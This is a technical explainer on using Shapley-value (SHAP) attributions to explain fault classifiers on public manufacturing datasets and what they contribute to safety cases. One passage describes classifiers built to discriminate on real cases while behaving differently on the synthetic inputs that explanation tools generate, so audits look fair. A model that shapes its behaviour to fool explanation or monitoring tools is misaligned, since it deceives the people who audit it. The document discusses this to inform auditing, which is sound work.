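# Explaining an industrial classifier with hundreds of inputs by Shapley values, and what this can contribute to safety assurance

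## What is being explained, and what a Shapley value is

Factories, vehicles and process plants have sensors that record temperatures, pressures, flows and machine settings, and many operators train classifiers on these records to predict faults or defective products. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases with known outcomes how to sort new cases into classes, here usually "fault" and "no fault". Accurate classifiers tend to be large, consisting of hundreds of decision trees added together or a neural network. When such a model also has hundreds of inputs, an engineer cannot tell from reading it why it put a particular part or machine in the fault class.

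Shapley-value attribution is a way to answer that question after training. It divides a single prediction among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can share what its members earn together. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the family of methods and software that does this for machine-learning models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) notes that people who work on fault detection more often explain a complex model afterwards than restrict themselves to a simple one, and lists SHAP among the common tools. Each input is a variable, either a sensor reading or a machine setting, which machine-learning papers usually call a "feature".

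### Three public datasets

Companies seldom publish their process data, so studies in this field reuse the same few public datasets. One of the older ones, SECOM, comes from a semiconductor production line. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SECOM* (2008) lists 1,567 production units with their sensor and process measurements, and 104 of them failed the in-house line test. The repository lists 591 variables, while *Explainable AutoML (xAutoML) with adaptive modeling for yield enhancement* (2024) lists 590. The paper also reports 41,951 missing readings (about 4.5% of the table) and 116 constant columns.

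SECOM's donors wrote that engineers typically have far more signals than they need. They asked for the variables to be ranked by their effect on yield, and added that causal relationships "may also be considered". Their baseline compared six ways of choosing forty variables for a simple classifier. The best caught about 59% of the failures and correctly passed about 74% of the good units, so any attribution computed on a classifier of that quality will quite often explain a wrong prediction.

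The second file, Scania's *IDA2016Challenge* (2017), comes from trucks in everyday use. It covers the air-pressure system, which supplies the brakes and gear changes, among other functions. The training set holds 60,000 cases, of which 1,000 are failures of one specific component of that system. The other 59,000 are trucks with failures in components unrelated to air pressure. The documentation gives 171 attributes, one of which is the class label, leaving 170 variables. A classifier trained on this file therefore learns to tell one kind of broken truck from another, and an explanation of its output concerns that difference rather than the difference between broken and healthy trucks.

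Bosch's production-line data set is much larger. *Using Big Data to Enhance the Bosch Production Line Performance* (Mangal and Kumar, 2017) describes 968 numeric variables, 2,140 categorical ones and 1,156 time stamps, from 51 stations on four production lines. *Failure Prediction in Production Line Based on Federated Learning* (2021) reports 6,879 failures among the 1,184,687 parts in the training set, or 0.58%.

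Faults are rare in all three, from about one case in fifteen down to one in 170. *Rare Class Prediction Model for Smart Industry in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Farrag, Ghali and Jin, 2024) lists this imbalance, noisy variables and missing values as common problems in real manufacturing data. Missing values are most extreme in Bosch's file, where only 5% of the numeric entries hold a reading, according to *Evaluating the Role of Data Enrichment Approaches Towards Rare Event Analysis* (2024). Many are missing simply because parts take different routes through the factory (Mangal and Kumar found 7,148 of them) and a part has no measurements from a station it never visited. But the route itself can be informative. Of the 24,543 parts that went through station 32, 4.7% failed, against roughly 0.6% elsewhere, and Mangal and Kumar suspect that the station does reprocessing.

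Near-duplicate variables are harder to count, but examples are easy to find. *CLAIRE* (Ghahramani and Zhou, 2026), which still uses SECOM, describes factory sensor data as noisy, redundant and highly correlated. In the Bosch file, time stamps from the same station often have the same value. Scania's file includes seven histograms, with one column per bin, and the bins of each histogram are related by construction. When two columns carry the same information, a classifier can rely on either, and it is not obvious which should get the credit.

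The variables are also hard to interpret. Scania anonymised its variables for proprietary reasons, and SECOM comes without descriptions. In the Bosch data, L3_S50_F4243 is measurement 4243 at station 50 on line 3, so an engineer who learns that this column mattered can find the station but does not know what it measured. These files are good for testing a calculation but poor for testing whether an explanation makes sense to somebody who knows the process.

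### Score, threshold and attribution

A classifier first computes a numerical score, usually the probability $p$ of a fault or the corresponding log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero when $p$ is 50%, negative below that and positive above. It then assigns a class by comparing the score with a threshold.

People choose thresholds for reasons outside the model. Mangal and Kumar tried every threshold on their predicted probabilities and kept the one with the best Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predicted and real classes that suits rare events. The best threshold was 0.11, and 3,235 parts lay above it. The coefficient was only 0.227, where 1 is perfect. Scania instead set a cost of 10 for a needless workshop check and 500 for a missed fault. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, those costs justify a check whenever the probability of a fault exceeds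 10/510, or about 2%.

An attribution is the share of one prediction's score, relative to the average score, that a method assigns to one variable. Writing $\phi_i$ for the attribution of variable $i$,

$$\text{score of this case} = \text{average score} + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d .$$

This equation does not include the threshold. With Mangal and Kumar's cut-off, a part at 0.12 and a part at 0.90 receive the same class, and moving the cut-off to 0.15 would change the first part's class but not any of the attributions. The attributions therefore explain why a part's score is so far above or below the average, which is slightly different from explaining why the part was rejected.

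The sign of an attribution and the choice of what counts as an input both cause confusion. UCI's file codes a failure as 1, so a positive attribution pushes the prediction towards failure, but Ghahramani and Zhou code success as 1, which would make the same effect negative. Mangal and Kumar compressed all 2,140 categorical variables into one column, a probability from a preliminary model, and that column became one of the most important in the final classifier. Attributions for the final classifier treat the column as a single input, so finding out which of the 2,140 variables contributed requires explaining the preliminary model too.

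### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, set out the rule in a RAND Corporation memorandum of 1951 and published it in 1953 as *A value for n-person games* (online reprint, 2009). He wanted to measure what taking part in a game is worth to a player, so that players could weigh up the prospect of having to play, and was not concerned with prediction. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

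A company makes a good illustration, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use one. The day's profit depends on which employees turn up. Call the profit $v(S)$ when the group $S$ is at work, and suppose the owner knows it for every possible group. The marginal contribution of employee $i$ to a group is the profit with $i$ minus the profit without. It differs from group to group, because a salesperson adds little on a day when nobody is there to make the product. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions over all groups that $i$ could join:

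$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, there are $|D|!$ possible orders, and in $|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!$ of them exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly $S$ is present when $i$ arrives, and the Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

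Shapley values explain a prediction by treating the variables as the players and the score as the profit. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier is not itself a game, because it needs a value for every input. The calculation therefore first needs a value function, a rule for what score the model gives when only some of the variables are known. In practice, this rule fills in the absent variables from reference cases. An absent variable may have a recorded reading that the calculation temporarily sets aside. This differs from a missing reading, such as a blank in the Bosch file, which is a fact about the part that the classifier takes as input.

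### Three sensors worked through

Suppose a machine has sensors for temperature (T), vibration (V) and pressure (P), and the classifier's average score is −4 in log-odds. For today's readings from this machine, the value function gives these gains over the average: 2 with T alone, 1 with V alone, 0 with P alone, 5 with T and V, 2 with T and P, 1 with V and P, and 5 with all three. The variables can be added in six orders, and each order gives one marginal contribution per variable.

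| Order of adding | T | V | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, V, P | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| T, P, V | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| V, T, P | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| V, P, T | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| P, T, V | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| P, V, T | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, for example, V comes first and raises the score by 1; T then raises the gain from 1 to 5, a contribution of 4. The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. The four groups T can join are the empty group, V alone, P alone, and V and P together, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its attribution is 2/3 + 4/6 + 2/6 + 4/3 = 3.

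The machine's score is therefore −4 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 1. This corresponds to a probability of about 73%, compared with about 1.8% at the average score of −4.

High temperature alone adds 2 and high vibration alone adds 1, but together they add 5. The extra 2 comes from the combination, and the rule splits it evenly, so temperature is attributed 3 and vibration 2. This seems reasonable, but it hides the interaction, which a maintenance engineer would probably like to know about. The attributions would be the same for a different machine on which temperature added 3 and vibration added 2 with no interaction.

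An attribution is also hard to use if its scale is not reported, because 3 in log-odds does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. Adding it first raises the probability from 1.8% to 27%, while adding it after vibration's attribution raises the probability from 12% to 73%. If the scores are converted to probabilities before the Shapley values are calculated, temperature gets about 39 percentage points and vibration about 32, which is closer to even than the 3 to 2 split in log-odds.

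### Why this rule and no other

The argument for the Shapley value is a proof that it is the only rule with a certain set of properties. The usual list has four, and the example illustrates most of them.

Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total gain, here 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. Symmetry means that two variables that contribute equally to every group get equal shares. A null player, which adds nothing to any group, gets zero, like pressure here. Additivity means that if a score is the sum of two other scores, each variable's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two. This is convenient in practice because the log-odds score of many tree-based classifiers is a sum over trees. Shapley used three axioms, and *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a version that combines efficiency and the null player property into one.

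Lundberg and Lee brought the argument to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP. Earlier researchers had already turned models into games, as Chen and colleagues note, but Lundberg and Lee contributed a theorem about explanation methods that present a prediction as a sum of contributions. It shows that only Shapley values satisfy three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy requires the contributions to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires an absent input to have a contribution of zero. Consistency requires that a variable's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs.

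The names can confuse readers of both literatures. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives "additivity" as the game-theory name for local accuracy. This property is called efficiency in the list above and does not involve adding two games.

The theorem makes the division much less arbitrary, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that it holds only once a value function is fixed, and that the choice of value function stays open. Two analysts with the same classifier and the same part can fill in the absent variables differently, get different attributions, and both be right that theirs is the unique fair division of the game they set up. The axioms also make no reference to the plant. They constrain arithmetic on the model's scores, and a model can score well or badly for reasons that no machinist would recognise.

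There is a price in computation too, since three variables have eight groups (counting the empty one) and every further variable doubles the number.

### One case and many cases

The explanations so far each cover a single case. The usual way to summarise what the classifier relies on in general is a global ranking, which orders the variables by the average absolute value of their attributions over a set of cases. Taking absolute values keeps a variable's positive and negative attributions from cancelling out.

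The two can disagree sharply when faults are rare. Suppose that over 1,000 machines temperature always moves the score up or down by 0.5, while pressure does nothing on 990 machines and adds 5 on the other ten. The average size of the effect is 0.5 for temperature and 0.05 for pressure. Pressure therefore ranks far down the list, and someone who saw only the ranking could easily drop it, even though it was the main reason for the alarm on those ten machines. In the Bosch data more than 99% of the parts are good, so a ranking over all parts mostly reflects why good parts score as they do. Averaging over only the failed parts may give a different order, so analysts should report which cases they averaged.

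Maged and colleagues found such a disagreement on simulated data with 1,000 cases and ten variables. The importance scores of a random forest, which describe the model as a whole, differed notably from an explanation of one case by LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. They attributed the difference to one method being global and the other local. This is plausible, but the two methods also measure importance differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

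Global rankings can be made without Shapley values. Mangal and Kumar ranked their variables by how often and how usefully the trees split on each one, and four time stamps from production line 3 ranked highest. This kind of ranking cannot be computed for a single part, so a line manager could not use it to find out why a particular housing or valve had been flagged. A large part of the appeal of Shapley attributions is that one calculation gives both a global ranking and an explanation for each part.

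### Where a safety case comes in

Some of these predictions affect safety. Scania's classifier, for example, is meant to monitor the air supply that a truck's brakes use. The operator of such a system may have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument usually starts from one broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until each is small enough to test. For a truck monitor, the broad claim might be that trucks of certain models, with a certain workshop schedule, do not stay on the road with a failing air-pressure system. The narrower claims would cover how many failures the classifier catches on trucks it was not trained on, whether the sensors behave in service as they did in the training data, and what happens when the monitor misses a failure.

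Test results provide much of this, but they don't show why the classifier succeeded. Maged and colleagues note that in fault detection generally, a model may reach high accuracy while its users find it difficult to know whether it has learned anything relevant. If the classifier relied on which workshop serviced the truck, for example, it could do very well on stored data and fail on the next fleet. An engineer might therefore want attributions to see what the score depends on and to find errors in the model before it goes into service. Once it is in service, mechanics can use them too, because an alarm that comes with two or three named readings is easier to act on than an alarm alone.

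Maged and colleagues also warn that the associations a model finds need not be causes, and give the example of a machine tool that overheats. An explanation of the alarm would point to the temperature reading. Engineers would still have to diagnose whether the cause was a failed thermostat, a coolant problem or a clogged nozzle, and they may have to shut the machine down to inspect it.

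## Deciding what it means for a variable to be absent

The three-sensor example began with a list of gains, such as 2 with temperature alone. A real classifier does not give such gains directly, because it needs an entry in every column. Leaving the absent columns blank does not help, even if the classifier accepts blanks, since in a file like Bosch's the record would then describe a part that took a different route.

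Most methods keep the single classifier and put substitute readings in the columns of the absent variables, though they differ in where the substitutes come from. They do this because training a separate classifier for each subset of variables would take $2^{170}$ classifiers for Scania's 170 variables, and the result would describe all of those classifiers together instead of the one in use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists an early paper that did train separate classifiers.

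### Three sources of substitute readings

Write $f$ for the classifier's score, $x$ for the case that needs explaining, $S$ for the group of known variables and $\bar S$ for the absent ones. A baseline value function takes every substitute from one reference case $r$, for example a machine just after its annual service:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,r_{\bar S})$$

A marginal value function uses many reference cases, the background data, and averages the scores:

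$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_S,\,b^{k}_{\bar S})$$

Here $b^1,\dots,b^K$ are the background cases. The software copies the known readings of $x$ over the matching columns of each background case, runs the classifier $K$ times and takes the mean. It does not check whether the copied readings fit the rest of the row. A conditional value function adds that check, because it averages only over cases that agree with the known readings:

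$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

If the known temperature is 90 °C, the conditional version replaces coolant pressure with values recorded when the temperature was about 90 °C, while the marginal version uses values from any time. The two versions give the same result when the variables are statistically independent, but readings from sensors on the same machine rarely are.

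For a linear score with weights $\beta_i$, the marginal attribution is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the variable's average in the background data. For any score, the marginal attribution equals the average of the baseline attributions computed with each background case in turn as the reference.

Shapley values also depend on whether the substitutes for several absent variables come from the same background row. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with two variables that always agree, both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half, and a score equal to their product. Drawing whole rows gives an average score of 0.5. Drawing each variable from a separate row gives 0.25, because half of the resulting pairs disagree. When both variables are 1, the score is 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide between them with whole rows and 0.75 with separate rows. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based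 Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, study separate draws because a sample of data is too small to estimate all the conditional averages properly, and they acknowledge that this method captures no correlations.

The terminology is inconsistent. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls the marginal version "random" and keeps "interventional" for substitutes that follow the causal structure of the data. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, likewise treats causal attribution as a third kind, which requires a causal diagram of the variables. A paper's definition can also differ from what its software computes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point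 out that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose SHAP method, uses the conditional version in its definition but computes the marginal one, while SHAP's algorithm for trees handles absence in its own way.

### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose a press has two sensors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, on the same bearing. They agree in all the plant's records, reading 0 and 1 equally often, and both now read 1. One classifier has the score $f=10x_1$ and ignores the second sensor, while another has the score $g=5x_1+5x_2$. The two scores are equal on every recorded case, so no test on plant data could tell the classifiers apart. For both, the average score is 5 and the current score is 10, so the Shapley values must divide a gain of 5 between the sensors.

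With marginal attribution, adding $x_1$ raises $f$ from 5 to 10 in either order and adding $x_2$ changes nothing, so the attributions are 5 and 0. For $g$, adding either sensor raises the output by 2.5 in either order, so both attributions are 2.5.

Conditional attribution works differently because a reading of 1 on $x_2$ implies a reading of 1 on $x_1$. Knowing $x_2$ alone therefore raises the expected value of $f$ to 10, even though $f$ does not use $x_2$. Whichever sensor comes first gets the whole gain of 5 and the other gets nothing, so each gets an average of 2.5 over the two orders. The calculation for $g$ is the same.

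| | $f=10x_1$ | $g=5x_1+5x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal attributions of $x_1$, $x_2$ | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Conditional attributions | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Baseline attributions, reference case 0, 0 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Score if $x_2$ fails to 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Score if $x_1$ fails to 0 | 0 | 5 |

The last two rows matter for safety. If $x_2$ fails and its reading drops to 0, $f$ stays at 10 while $g$ falls to 5. If $x_1$ fails, $f$ falls to 0. With an alarm threshold of 4, $g$ would keep the alarm on if either sensor failed, but $f$ would turn it off if $x_1$ failed. An engineer who relies on the second sensor as a backup needs to know which classifier is running, but cannot tell from the conditional attributions, which are identical for both.

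The marginal attributions show the difference but understate it. A failed $x_1$ lowers $f$ by 10 points, but its attribution is only 5 because the comparison is with the average reading of 0.5. Using the failed readings as the reference case gives attributions of 10 and 0 for $f$ and 5 and 5 for $g$, which match the real drops because both scores are plain sums. If the classifier contains interactions, the engineer should put in the failed reading and rerun the classifier.

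### The model or the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a version of this example, with scores a tenth of the size, to argue for marginal attribution. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number fed into a program. Temperature and vibration may well influence each other in the bearing, but inside the computer the inputs alone determine the score. To find an input's contribution, one sets that input by hand and lets the others vary as they usually do. The marginal formula gives exactly the average score under this intervention, and deriving it requires no knowledge of how the plant works.

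Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages in 2017, found them hard to compute, and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the definition was wrong and that SHAP should use marginal averages. They wrote partly to discourage others from changing the software to follow the original definition.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) had proposed such an improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They consider the conditional average the right target because it is the best guess at the score when only some readings are available, and they warn that the marginal shortcut can give very wrong explanations. They offer several ways to estimate the conditional distribution, including fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the variables and weighting the training cases by how close they are to the known readings. In a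 simulation with ten skewed variables, the best method used the weighting when at most three variables were known and the normal distribution otherwise. Its average error was 0.199 per attribution, against 1.182 for the usual marginal calculation.

They also explained a classifier that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 variables, some of them strongly correlated. For one customer, the same group of related variables gave the largest push towards default under the conditional version and the largest push away from default under the marginal version.

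Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, on linear models with simulated data and with smartphone motion data, and found marginal attributions more accurate. But each group chose a reference that favoured its own kind of attribution. Aas and colleagues measured errors against exact conditional values, while Janzing and colleagues measured them against $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the marginal attribution of a linear model. The experiments show that the two quantities differ too much on dependent data for either to safely approximate the other, but they don't show which one an engineer should want.

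*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the answer depends on the use, and tests one use of each kind. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's variables by attribution, and reset up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when marginal attributions set the order. This is almost inevitable for a linear score, because a variable's marginal attribution is exactly the amount by which resetting it lowers the score. The result does show that marginal attributions are useful for predicting how this particular model's output changes when somebody edits its inputs.

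Their second test used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that penalises the total size of its weights and tends to keep one of several correlated variables and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. A factory searching hundreds of sensors for those worth a closer look has a similar task.

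Chen and colleagues then found a faster way to get much the same result. The elastic net, a relative of the lasso, also penalises the squares of the weights and so spreads weight over correlated variables. Marginal attributions of an elastic net recovered more of the true genes than those of a lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional attributions took six hours on a laptop.

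In the example of the two bearing sensors, the lasso's penalty is 10 for both $f$ and $g$, so it favours neither. The elastic net also penalises squared weights, which add up to 100 for $f$ and 50 for $g$, so it favours $g$. An engineer who wants a classifier to use both sensors can therefore train it with the elastic net and check the result with marginal attributions.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends marginal attributions for sparse models, which use few of their inputs, and conditional ones for highly correlated inputs. This is hard to apply in a factory, where sparse models of highly correlated inputs are common and both recommendations apply at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead bases the choice on purpose, with marginal attribution for debugging a model and conditional attribution for measuring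 predictive importance in the observed data. This seems the better rule, because a safety engineer who asks how a sensor failure would affect an alarm is asking about the model, which calls for marginal attribution.

### Trouble with the conditional version

Conditional attribution has a weakness with continuous readings. A sensor that records several decimal places seldom gives exactly the same value twice. If an analyst applies the conditional formula literally to the recorded data, the only case that matches today's reading may be today's case itself. The first variable in each order is then credited with the whole gain, and after averaging, each of 170 variables gets 1/170 of it.

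Sundararajan and Najmi saw this happen on a diabetes data set with 442 patients and ten variables. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten variables received identical attributions. Counting near matches as matches avoided the problem, but the attributions then changed with the definition of "near", and the researchers found no clear way to choose a definition. Even without the noise, seven variables that their linear model did not use received nonzero attributions.

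More broadly, they call the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason for choosing any one version, because so many versions formally satisfy it. They then prove a separate theorem for the baseline version, with axioms about the model itself, including one that gives zero to any variable the model does not use.

Kumar and colleagues object that adding a redundant variable can change the conditional attributions of the others, which should worry anyone with hundreds of overlapping columns. Suppose the data file also contains a third copy of the bearing reading, which neither classifier uses. All three columns carry the same information, so the conditional attribution of each becomes 5/3, or about 1.67. The combined share of the original pair falls from 5 to 3.33, although neither the model nor the machine has changed. The attribution of an unrelated variable can also change if it interacts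 with the bearing reading, because the variable comes before a single copy in half of the orders but before both of two copies in only a third.

Credit for unused variables can legitimately be used for one purpose, to check whether a model indirectly depends on something its developers deliberately left out, such as the identity of a workshop. Chen and colleagues fitted a mortality model without body mass index and found that the conditional version still gave the index some credit, because it correlates with variables in the model. They add that a simple correlation analysis would also find variables that stand in for an omitted one.

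### Readings that cannot occur together

The marginal version also has a drawback, since it runs the model on combinations of readings that the plant never produces. Chen and colleagues credit this objection to Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), who, like Aas and colleagues, proposed a way of drawing substitutes that preserves the dependence between variables. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-input model in which the third input is the product of the other two. A plant file might well contain voltage, current and power in this relation. If power is absent, its substitute comes from another hour and almost certainly will not equal the product of the voltage and current beside it.

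The classifier still returns a score for such a row, but its training data contained nothing similar. For the linear $g$, the score at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ is predictable from the formula. A large tree ensemble or a neural network could give almost any score there, and two training runs could produce models that match on all real cases but differ on this one. The explanation of an ordinary case then depends partly on how the model extrapolates.

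This also makes deception possible. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built classifiers that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the odd combinations of inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair. A supplier could in principle use the same method to hide a classifier's dependence on one variable.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions a compromise that computes the marginal quantity but allows only realistic substitutes. It would not help with the two bearing sensors, because the scores $f$ and $g$ are equal on every combination that the plant has ever produced, and a method confined to those combinations cannot distinguish them. To find out which sensor the alarm depends on, a safety engineer has to run the model on inputs where the two sensors disagree. This is a reasonable test, because a broken sensor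 produces just that disagreement.

But marginal attribution covers much more than a single sensor failure. It also averages over rows that combine 100 readings from today with 70 from another day, which no plausible fault would produce. Engineers can therefore use marginal attributions to choose which sensors to test for failure, but they should measure the size of the effect in the test itself.

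### Which cases to compare with

An analyst who chooses the marginal or baseline version must still choose the reference cases. Kumar and colleagues describe this as choosing a contrast, because the attributions explain why the case has this score rather than the reference score. A mechanic probably wants to know why a truck differs from a healthy truck. The average over all cases is a vaguer comparison, and sometimes no real case is close to it. In the bearing example, the average score is 5, but every recorded score is 0 or 10.

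A single reference case makes the contrast concrete but is hard to choose well. Chen and colleagues' 2022 survey shows that using a row of zeros as the reference case can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero is arbitrary. In a temperature column, for example, it depends on whether the sensor reports Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the average output for a similar reason.

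*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) proposes, for neural networks, a reference case for which the model's output equals a chosen value. For an alarm, this could be a case whose score is exactly at the threshold. The attributions would then add up to how far the alarm's score is above the threshold, which brings them closer to explaining why the alarm went off.

How much it matters whether the background contains healthy cases only or all cases depends on how common faults are. Because the marginal attribution is an average over background cases, a background with a fraction $p$ of faulty cases gives

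$$\phi_i^{\text{all}}=(1-p)\,\phi_i^{\text{healthy}}+p\,\phi_i^{\text{faulty}},$$

where the superscripts name the cases in the background. Take a linear score that rises by 0.2 in log-odds per degree, with an average temperature of 60 °C in healthy machines and 80 °C in faulty ones. A machine at 85 °C gets a temperature attribution of 5 against a healthy background. Against all cases, with faults as rare as in the Bosch data, it gets 4.98. Against a background that is half faulty it gets only 3.

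When faults are rare, the choice between using only healthy cases and using all cases usually makes little difference. Scania's file has no healthy trucks, so it does not allow this choice.

Choosing background cases by product or operating mode may well matter more. If the background mixes two products that run at different temperatures, part of each temperature attribution reflects which product was on the line. For loan decisions, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest picking a reference case that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so that those variables receive zero attribution. In a factory, an analyst could match the reference on product type and ambient humidity, so that the attributions fall only on settings an operator can adjust.

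### Log-odds or probability

The choice of output scale affects more than the units. Aas and colleagues note that when attributions divide a probability, the sum of some of them can be below 0 or above 1. Log-odds avoid this, but people find them hard to interpret, and Aas and colleagues conclude that the choice of scale is more practical than mathematical.

When faults are rare, the choice between log-odds and probability can also change a global ranking. Raising the fault probability from 0.01% to 0.1% adds about 2.3 in log-odds, as does raising it from 50% to 91%. In probability, the first increase is only 0.09 percentage points and the second is 41. Most cases in a dataset like Bosch's are good parts with low fault probabilities, so a log-odds ranking may favour variables that separate safe parts from extremely safe ones. A probability ranking gives more weight to variables that shift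 fault probabilities in the middle of the range.

Neither ranking is wrong. But if the threshold is 11%, as it was for Mangal and Kumar, a variable that only moves a part's predicted probability between 0.01% and 0.1% doesn't affect which parts the classifier rejects.

### Filled-in readings and rebalanced classes

Many classifiers require the developer to fill in missing readings, such as those in SECOM, before training. The explanation then treats the filled-in number as if a sensor had measured it. If the developer uses the column's average and the score is linear, the marginal attribution against the same data is $\beta_i(\mu_i-\mu_i)=0$. An engineer would read this zero as a sensor in its normal range, although the sensor reported nothing. If the developer instead fills in an extreme code such as −999, the column can receive a large attribution caused by the missing reading.

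Estimating the missing value from neighbouring sensors is a more careful method, but the credit then goes to the column with the estimate, even though all its information came from the neighbours. An analyst can correct this by treating the estimation step as part of the model and explaining the raw inputs. Another common practice is to add a yes-or-no column that records whether the reading was missing. Because that column and the filled-in value depend on each other completely, drawing a substitute for each separately from its marginal distribution produces rows in which a reading is both present and missing. It is safer to add or remove the two columns together, as one variable.

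Developers also rebalance the training data, for example by repeating faulty cases until they make up half of the total. In the Bosch file this would change the odds of a failure from 1:171 to even. If the classifier fitted both versions perfectly, rebalancing would raise every log-odds score by $\ln 171$, about 5.1. Subtracting the average score cancels this constant, so the log-odds attributions would not change if the background data stayed the same.

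The attributions would change a great deal on the probability scale, since a part with a true failure risk of 0.5% would now score about 46%. Real classifiers do not fit perfectly, and rebalancing may also change which variables they use. Using the rebalanced training set as the background is an error that is easier to avoid. In the temperature example, it reduces the attribution from about 5 to 3, because the comparison is now with a plant where half of all machines are faulty.

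## Computing attributions for hundreds of variables

Once an analyst has fixed the value function, every variable's Shapley value is determined, but computing it can take a great deal of arithmetic. The three-sensor example needed the gains of eight groups. SECOM's 590 variables form $2^{590}$ groups, or about $4\times10^{177}$. Dropping the 116 constant columns, whose marginal attributions are zero, still leaves about $5\times10^{142}$ groups.

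*Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the practical limit of exact enumeration at about 20 variables. With more variables, an analyst can estimate the Shapley values from a sample of variable groups, which works for any classifier, or use the structure of a particular kind of model, especially decision trees.

### Permutation sampling

Since the Shapley value is an average over orders of the variables, the simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders. The software shuffles the variables, starts with all of them absent and adds them one by one. After each addition, it recomputes the value function and credits the change to the variable just added, so one order gives one contribution for every variable. The average has no systematic error, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

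With 590 variables, each order needs about 590 new evaluations of the value function, and with 100 background rows each evaluation takes 100 runs of the classifier. Explaining one case with 100 orders therefore takes about 5.9 million runs (100 × 590 × 100). This is about a minute at ten microseconds per run, or more than an hour and a half at a millisecond per run. A global ranking needs hundreds of such explanations.

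Leaving out variables that contribute nothing to any group reduces the number of runs without changing the Shapley values of the others. If a tree-based classifier splits on only 150 of the 590 columns, the marginal attributions take 1.5 million runs. The software can also draw one random background row per order instead of averaging over all 100, which cuts the original number of runs to 59,000. The result is still right on average, but the contributions usually vary more. For a linear score, for example, averaging over all 100 rows gives exact attributions after a single order, while drawing single rows leaves some noise.

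### What sampling error does to close ranks

Suppose that each variable's contribution varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. After $M$ orders, the standard error of its attribution is $0.5/\sqrt{M}$. If the errors of two variables are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2}\times0.5/\sqrt{M}$, which is about 0.07 for 100 orders. Bringing it down to 0.01 takes

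$$M=\frac{2\times0.5^2}{0.01^2}=5{,}000$$

orders, or 295 million runs of the classifier with the full background.

*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that sampling errors approach a normal distribution, so we can calculate how often sampling will rank two variables in the wrong order. If their true attributions are 0.30 and 0.25, sampling 100 orders ranks them wrongly about one time in four. With 5,000 orders this almost never happens, but a pair only 0.01 apart is still ranked wrongly about one time in six. In the middle of a list of 590 variables, the gaps may well be nearer 0.001. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take 500,000 orders, so it is more sensible to report such variables as tied.

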